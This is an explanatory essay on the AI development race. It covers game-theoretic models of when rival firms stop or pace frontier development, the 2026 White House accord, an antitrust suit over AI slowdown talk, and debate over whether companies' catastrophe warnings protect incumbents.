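Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why companies that share this preference might still fail to slow down. Their model has two firms that care only about profit. Each firm develops its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. Its profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. Developing the more advanced technology carries a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

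A firm gains from continuing as long as the proportional rise in its profits is greater than the risk it runs. In one version, the firms compete for shares of a prize. If they are level, they stop no later than time T, where

T = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀)

Here β is how fast the prize grows with a firm's own technology, γ is how strongly each firm's share depends on being ahead, λ₀ is the initial rate of disaster, and κ is how fast that rate grows. Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values include β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. With these values, if being ahead does not matter (γ = 0), the firms stop at a T of about 1.0, when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3. If γ = 1, they may continue until T is about 3.5, when the rate reaches 0.8. Rivalry makes the firms accept much more danger, but they still stop eventually, because each firm knows that if it stops at T, its rival will see this and stop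 too.

This reassuring result depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If firms learn this slowly enough, one that stops falls behind while its rival continues. Both racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing course alone. If they learn it quickly, each firm would like to stop second, so both stop slightly too late. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival of being a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, learning faster can at first worsen the outcome, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

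Stopping for good is a much stronger commitment than pacing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can choose any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' maximum. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the danger grows as that gap widens. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and a rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

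Their results depend on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race forever from the safety line. The example column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

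The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race instead of pacing. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down alone. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm's future is worth 0.400 if both pace from the safety line and 0.345 if both race, in units of its initial rate of profit. If a firm is slightly ahead and slows down until a rival determined to race catches up, its future is worth 0.340. Both firms would therefore be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race.

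Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals learn about a new model only when its developer deploys it, six months after building it. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone responds. In the middle range of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if rivals learn of new models soon enough. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models create this difficulty, and embedded evaluators would reduce it if their findings reached competitors.

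In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits for it, giving up its lead in return for safety. Amodei's proposal would instead let leading developers keep their commercial advantage, which gives followers less reason to join.

Neither model is a forecast. Each has only two firms, which lose only their own profits in a disaster. A sincere safety motive would help, because pacing would be easier to sustain if managers also cared about the people harmed. Development has no direct cost in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, so the model can't be used to study how much firms invest.

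Warnings may also fail to slow companies that believe in a decisive prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt everyone. Under these assumptions, greater danger widens the range of conditions in which firms rationally deploy AI at an expected loss. A firm that holds back gains little in this model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models it keeps earning from what it has already built. Executives who agree about the danger could therefore act in opposite ways, depending on how much they think second place is worth. The paper finds that well-designed liability could still deter firms in such a race.

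### The White House Accord and antitrust law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. They also agreed to meet regularly about standards. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps.

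The terms, as these reports describe them, include no limit on pace or spending. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The companies therefore gave up little by signing. The auditors could make individual models safer, but they report to the audited company's board. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint lasts because each firm can see what its rival is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic did more to meet that condition by publishing loss curves later in the autumn, which no one required them to do.

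An agreement with real limits would raise a legal problem. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

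Public statements alone are a weak basis for an antitrust claim. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, since competitors can act alike without one. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all. But a private pact to develop AI more slowly would be legally risky, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

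To sustain pacing, companies would have to share information about unreleased products and slow down on condition that rivals do too, which is close to the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. A waiver would remove that obstacle, but it could also protect an ordinary cartel. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its November 2026 publication *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. The legal risk is a fair reason for developers to avoid joint limits, but it does not stop any of them from slowing down alone.

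### Do warnings protect the companies that give them?

Critics have long suspected that warnings of catastrophe serve large developers' interests. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused big technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thinks pacing the frontier "functions like a moat". Expensive testing rules could keep out small companies, and warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face the same accusations.

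Defenders of the companies answer that their leaders gave these warnings before they had any market to protect, and the record largely supports them. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, named AI as his top risk for the century in a 2011 interview. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, though that paper dealt mostly with practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase, and contained little about extinction. These early warnings cannot have been meant to protect sales, since there were none, but they were not entirely disinterested, because fear of Google helped OpenAI attract Musk's money.

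The other half of the defence is that companies have made sacrifices. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The delayed release of Claude and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms support his claim, and OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 release is a smaller example. These sacrifices were real, but none kept either company from the frontier for long. Anthropic staff have also said things that would be odd as marketing. Trent himself reports that shortly before the company sold shares to the public, its alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

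Whether safety warnings protect incumbents depends on the rules they lead to. California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens the leaders and mostly spares newcomers. A limit on frontier capability would also hold back the leader and let followers catch up. Compulsory licences or restrictions on open-weight models would protect incumbents far better. Altman favoured licences when OpenAI was clearly ahead and turned against them once its lead shrank. OpenAI also opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, while Anthropic cautiously favoured it after lawmakers weakened it.
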